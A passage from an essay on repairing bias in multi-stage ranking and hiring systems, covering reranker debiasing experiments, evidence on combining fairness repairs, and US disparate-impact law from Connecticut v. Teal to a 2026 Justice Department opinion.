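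Park and colleagues asked questions with two correct answers, one man and one woman. The system should reply "both", and the disparity is the share of replies naming only the man minus the share naming only the woman. On questions from the RoMQA dataset, the system favoured men on actors and filmmakers but women on human rights, so the researchers trained a separate version of the reranker for each of nine topics.

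To create the training data, they gave the generator one retrieved document at a time and sampled five replies. If the system favoured men on a topic, the reranker learned to prefer documents that led the generator to name the woman. A penalty kept the reranker's scores close to the original ones. The table averages the size of each topic's disparity, ignoring its direction.

| System | Disparity, RoMQA | Accuracy, RoMQA |
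|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0169 | 55.1% |
| Retriever retrained once for all topics | 0.0162 | 54.3% |
| Retriever retrained for each topic | 0.0118 | 54.8% |
| Reranker retrained once for all topics | 0.0175 | 55.5% |
| Reranker retrained for each topic | 0.0083 | 55.2% |

The separate rerankers cut the disparity by 51 percent on RoMQA and by 40 percent on a second dataset, TREC Fair Ranking, without further training on its questions. With a different reranker or either of two other generators, the reduction on RoMQA was 31 to 33 percent. Training and checking one version for one topic took 0.44 GPU-hours, so trying all 16 combinations of settings for nine topics would take about 63 GPU-hours.

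The table is not enough to determine whether it is better to repair the reranker or the retriever. The retrievers learned from the gender of each document's subject, while the rerankers learned from the generator's replies, so the training data may explain the difference. Treating topics separately also made a large difference for both components. Park and colleagues kept only topics where the disparity had the same direction in the validation and test data. A team that can't see its future users' questions can't filter topics this way, so it will sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

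The main objection is that a reranker can't restore documents the retriever never found. Park and colleagues give this as a reason not to risk damaging the retriever, but it also limits their own repair. Their experiments hardly tested this limit, because even before any repair, the five documents given to the generator included the relevant person's article at least 81 percent of the time for each gender on every topic, and usually over 90 percent. If a retriever misses most of the relevant documents about women, the team has to repair it or have it return a longer list. If it finds the documents but the answers are still uneven, the reranker is a sensible place to start, though a reverse-biased embedder is an alternative.

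### Do several repairs beat one?

Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested combinations of repairs to a single yes-or-no classifier. They used two methods that alter the training data, four that alter the training process and three that alter the finished predictions. They ran all 60 combinations of at most one method of each type, including one with no repairs, on four datasets and scored the results on nine fairness measures.

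Two repairs were fairer than one on average, but not reliably. Ghai and colleagues compared the average result of all single repairs with that of all pairs for each dataset and measure, and the single repairs did better in 44 percent of cases. Three repairs were fairer than two in only half of the cases. They also gave worse accuracy or F1 scores 75 percent of the time, though that figure comes from only eight comparisons (two measures on four datasets). The choice of methods also matters. One combination of three was among the ten best settings more often than any other, but replacing its last method produced the combination that was most often among the ten worst.

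More repairs narrowed the gaps between groups. The share of measures that differed by less than 0.01 between groups rose from 2 percent with no repairs to 12 percent with three. But average F1 scores fell from 69 to 61 percent for the advantaged group and from 63 to 49 percent for the disadvantaged one. On the Adult census data, 13 settings reduced the difference in false negative rates, but 10 of them raised the rate for at least one group.

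Three repairs also increased the share of people who received a favourable decision by 7 percentage points. Some of these gains can't carry over to rankings, because a classifier can approve more people but a ranking has only one first place. All the tests used logistic regression with default settings, so better-tuned repairs might combine differently.

### A procedure for choosing

A team could put this evidence to use as follows.

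1. Measure the disparity separately by topic, country or type of user. When Park and colleagues trained one reranker for topics with opposite biases, the average disparity rose slightly.
2. Check whether the retriever supplies enough good items from each group. If it doesn't, lengthen the list or repair the retriever first. Wang and Joachims's cut-off rules estimate how long the list has to be.
3. Simulate the repairs singly and in combination, with the later stages running as they do now. In the earlier example with six vacancies, neither repair worked without the other, and the hiring managers in Bower and colleagues' example would cancel a fairer interview stage.
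4. Estimate each repair's cost, loss of accuracy and need for labels, and how much of the simulated gain it will achieve. Retraining can reverse the order of the components.
5. If the weights contribute to the disparity, tune them before retraining any model. Hsu and colleagues improved equality on all four datasets this way, with a small loss of usefulness on one.
6. Make the repair with the largest expected gain that fits the budget and the other limits. Check the results for each group as well as the gap, because many of the repairs that Ghai and colleagues tested narrowed a gap by making a group worse off.
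7. Recalculate the effects of the remaining repairs before starting another. In the German Credit experiment, the effect of repairing one signal doubled after two others had been repaired.

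## Must an unfair component be repaired if the final result is fair?

A company that finds a biased component can remove the bias, or leave the component alone and offset the bias at a later step. Either approach can give the groups equal results overall, but the two approaches benefit different individuals. The most developed treatment of whether that difference matters is in American employment law.

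### Two ways to reach equal results

Suppose 50 capable people from group A and 50 from group B apply for 30 jobs. All 50 from group A pass a first-stage test, but only 30 from group B do, because some of the questions have nothing to do with the job. The company could offset this by hiring 15 people at random from those who passed in each group. Or it could replace the irrelevant questions, so that everyone capable passes, and then hire 15 at random from each group.

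| Capable applicants | Chance of a job, bias offset | Chance of a job, test repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (50 people) | 30% | 30% |
| Group B, passed the original test (30) | 50% | 30% |
| Group B, failed the original test (20) | 0% | 30% |

Group B's average chance is 30 percent either way, so an audit of the final result would find no gap. But offsetting leaves 20 capable people in the group with no chance, for a reason unrelated to the job, and extra jobs for other members don't make up for that. The offset can also disappear when another stage changes. If a new manager hires at random from everyone who passed, group B's share falls from 15 jobs to about 11.

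The case for offsetting is that the final results are what affect each group, and a repair may be slow or impossible, for instance if another company owns the test. While the test stays as it is, refusing to offset would leave group B with about four fewer jobs and would not help the 20 people the test wrongly rejected. Emelianov and colleagues showed that requiring every stage to be fair can also lower the quality of the final selection. When two biases cancel, repairing only one makes the result less fair.

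The individual's complaint is stronger when the bias falls unevenly within a group. If a biased signal lowers everyone's total in group B by 2 points, adding 2 points to each total corrects them all. If it lowers half of the totals by 4 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the same adjustment leaves the first half 2 points too low and makes the rest 2 points too high. A stage that rejects people is the extreme case, because those it wrongly rejects are removed from the ranking entirely and no later adjustment can help them.

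### Connecticut v. Teal

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination in the United States. Since *Griggs*, the diploma case mentioned earlier, courts have read it to cover disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disproportionately excludes one group without good reason, even if the employer didn't intend it to. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered an employer that had offset such an impact.

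Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the post, they first had to pass a written exam, and all four failed. The figures below come from the U.S. Supreme Court, except for the number of white candidates who passed and the second-step rates, which are calculated from the Court's other figures.

| Step | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio of rates |
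|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | – |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion after passing | 11 (42%) | 35 (17%) | 2.49 |
| Won promotion, share of all candidates | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

The first ratio is below 0.80, and federal guidelines generally treat a ratio that low as evidence of adverse impact. The second step more than offset this difference. In choosing whom to promote, the state considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed. It made the promotions more than a year after the employees sued and about a month before the trial. It then argued that its fair "bottom line" was a complete defence.

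The Court rejected this by five votes to four. Justice Brennan's majority opinion relied on a clause that forbids an employer to classify employees in ways that would deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. The majority read this as protecting each person's chance to compete on job-related criteria, however many people from the same group eventually succeed. It reasoned that hiring other people of the same race doesn't undo the wrong to someone harmed by an openly racist policy, and that the same is true for someone harmed by a neutral-looking exam. A balanced result can help an employer answer a charge of intentional discrimination, but these employees didn't need to prove intent.

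The ruling sent the case back to the lower courts without requiring the state to drop the exam. The state could still win by showing that the exam measured skills the job needed. *Teal* therefore requires a justification for a component that shuts people out, but it does not support the idea that every component with a gap must be repaired.

Justice Powell, in dissent, agreed that Title VII aims to protect individuals but said that disparate impact is a way of proving discrimination with group figures. A claimant shows that a process rejects an unusually large share of her group and asks the court to infer that it discriminated against her. Powell argued that if she may use group figures from one step, the employer must be free to answer with figures from the whole process. Most lower courts that had directly considered the question had taken the same view. McConnell, in *Affirmative Action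 after Teal*, remarked on the reversal of roles, with the liberal justices stressing the individual's rights and the conservatives dissenting.

Powell had a point that group figures can't show whether Teal herself would have passed a better exam. But the promotion figures are no better evidence about the exam, because they reflect how the state treated people who had already passed it. Powell made a more troubling argument in a footnote: an employer could drop the pass mark and fold the test results into one overall decision, and even on the majority's reasoning it would then be liable only if its final decisions had a disparate impact. Connecticut could then have promoted Black candidates merely in proportion to their numbers, which would have meant about 7 promotions instead of 11.

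### Naming the practice

*Teal* allows a claimant to challenge one component, and a later rule usually requires her to do so. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), non-white workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that they held most of the cannery jobs and few of the better ones. The Supreme Court held that such figures were not enough and that claimants had to identify the specific practices responsible. It reasoned that employers could otherwise protect themselves only by adopting racial quotas.

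Congress reversed other parts of *Wards Cove* in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept this requirement. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), a claimant must show that each particular practice she challenges causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact. A simulated repair could serve as evidence that a component causes the impact and, if the repaired system selects equally good candidates, that such an alternative exists.

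As an exception, the court may treat the whole process as one practice if the claimant can demonstrate that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A memorandum that Congress designated as the legislative history of this part of the Act gives the example of minimum height and weight requirements used together to measure strength.

The 1991 Act also restricts offsetting. Employers may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. If a court treats a hiring model as such a test, adding 2 points to every total in group B would be illegal.

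### Are multiplied scores one practice or several?

Many hiring tools use a formula that adds or multiplies scores from several models. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the elements of such a formula are capable of separation, and neither *Teal* nor *Wards Cove* involved one.

An employer would argue that the signals can be analyzed separately, because the tool records each score and an analyst can simulate a repair to any one of them. This argument is convincing when a single repair removes much of the disparity, as it did in Wang and colleagues' production recommender. It is much less convincing when only a joint repair has any effect, as in the example of six vacancies. A claimant required to show that each signal causes the disparity could then fail for both signals, even though the two together plainly cause it. Paetzold and Willborn, in *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, use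 the word "concurrence" for cases where an employer screens with two or more practices, and they show that it complicates the analysis of causation.

The words "for analysis" favour the claimant here, because they suggest that the question is whether anyone can work out each element's effect separately. Storing the scores in separate columns doesn't settle that. A claimant could also avoid the exception by naming the formula that combines the scores as the particular practice. When the unfairness comes from multiplying the signals, as with the four books, that formula is the most natural thing to challenge.

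A claimant who wins this argument, so that the whole formula counts as one practice, has to show a disparity in the formula's results, and a fair bottom line would defeat her claim. She would be in the position Powell described, with no separate exam to attack. An employer would therefore want the court to treat the formula as a single practice if the final list is fair but one signal is biased, and to split it into parts if the list is unfair.

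The formula that combines the components can't settle where *Teal* stops applying. Connecticut could have scored its exam 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then multiplied that by a score for everything else. Anyone who failed would have had a total of zero and still been excluded. Scoring a fail as 0.01 would have changed almost nothing in practice. The majority's reasoning ought to cover both versions, because each lets one component shut a person out. It is harder to apply when a weak result on one signal only lowers someone's place in the ranking.

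In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*, decided six years after *Teal*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended disparate-impact analysis to subjective judgments. It did so partly because an employer could otherwise avoid that analysis by adding a brief interview to a test, while still giving the test almost as much weight as the employer liked. But *Watson* did not settle whether a claimant can challenge one component of a combined score when the final selections are even across groups.

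### The 2026 opinion

The federal government now rejects much of this body of law. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, sent an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, concludes that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it imposes liability for effects alone and so pushes employers into decisions based on race. On its reading, disparate impact can only be used to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

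The opinion would make a component much easier to defend. An employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Connecticut's exam would probably pass. The claimant would need to allege facts from the outset showing that the practice itself, rather than another practice or an outside cause, produced the disparity. She would also have to prove that an equally effective alternative has less impact.

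That makes it even more important to find the responsible component. A footnote in the opinion asserts that the business-necessity defence would be impossible to apply unless the challenger had identified a specific practice. The 1991 exception addresses this problem by letting a court treat the whole process as the practice, but the opinion mentions neither the exception nor *Teal*.

In the opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel also objects to offsetting, but it argues that an offset harms members of other groups, whereas Brennan's objection for the *Teal* majority was that it does nothing for the person already excluded. The Office adds that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it in order to alter the racial balance. By that reasoning, retraining a hiring model with a penalty for racial gaps would also be suspect. Removing exam questions because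 they don't predict performance would be safer, since that reason would hold whatever the effect on each group.

An employer also has more freedom to repair a component before using it on applicants than to correct the results afterwards. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that the city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact, which it lacked. But the majority said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

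The opinion is not a court ruling. It doesn't change Title VII or stop private claimants from suing for disparate impact, so *Teal* and the 1991 rule still apply in court (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). However, the Justice Department and the EEOC had already dropped the theory because of a 2025 executive order, and the opinion may make employers less sure whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintended bias (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026).

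Critics disagree about what is wrong with the opinion. Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, who defend disparate impact, argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). Morenoff (2026) admires the constitutional analysis but thinks it leaves a problem with the text of the clause on which *Teal* rests.

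Agencies have since begun to change their rules. On June 29 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective July 6. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defense, which makes offsetting riskier. OPM, the government's personnel office, has removed references to the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its regulations. The Uniform Guidelines contain the 80 percent rule and a partial bottom-line policy, under which agencies would not usually act against one component if the whole process had no adverse impact. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.
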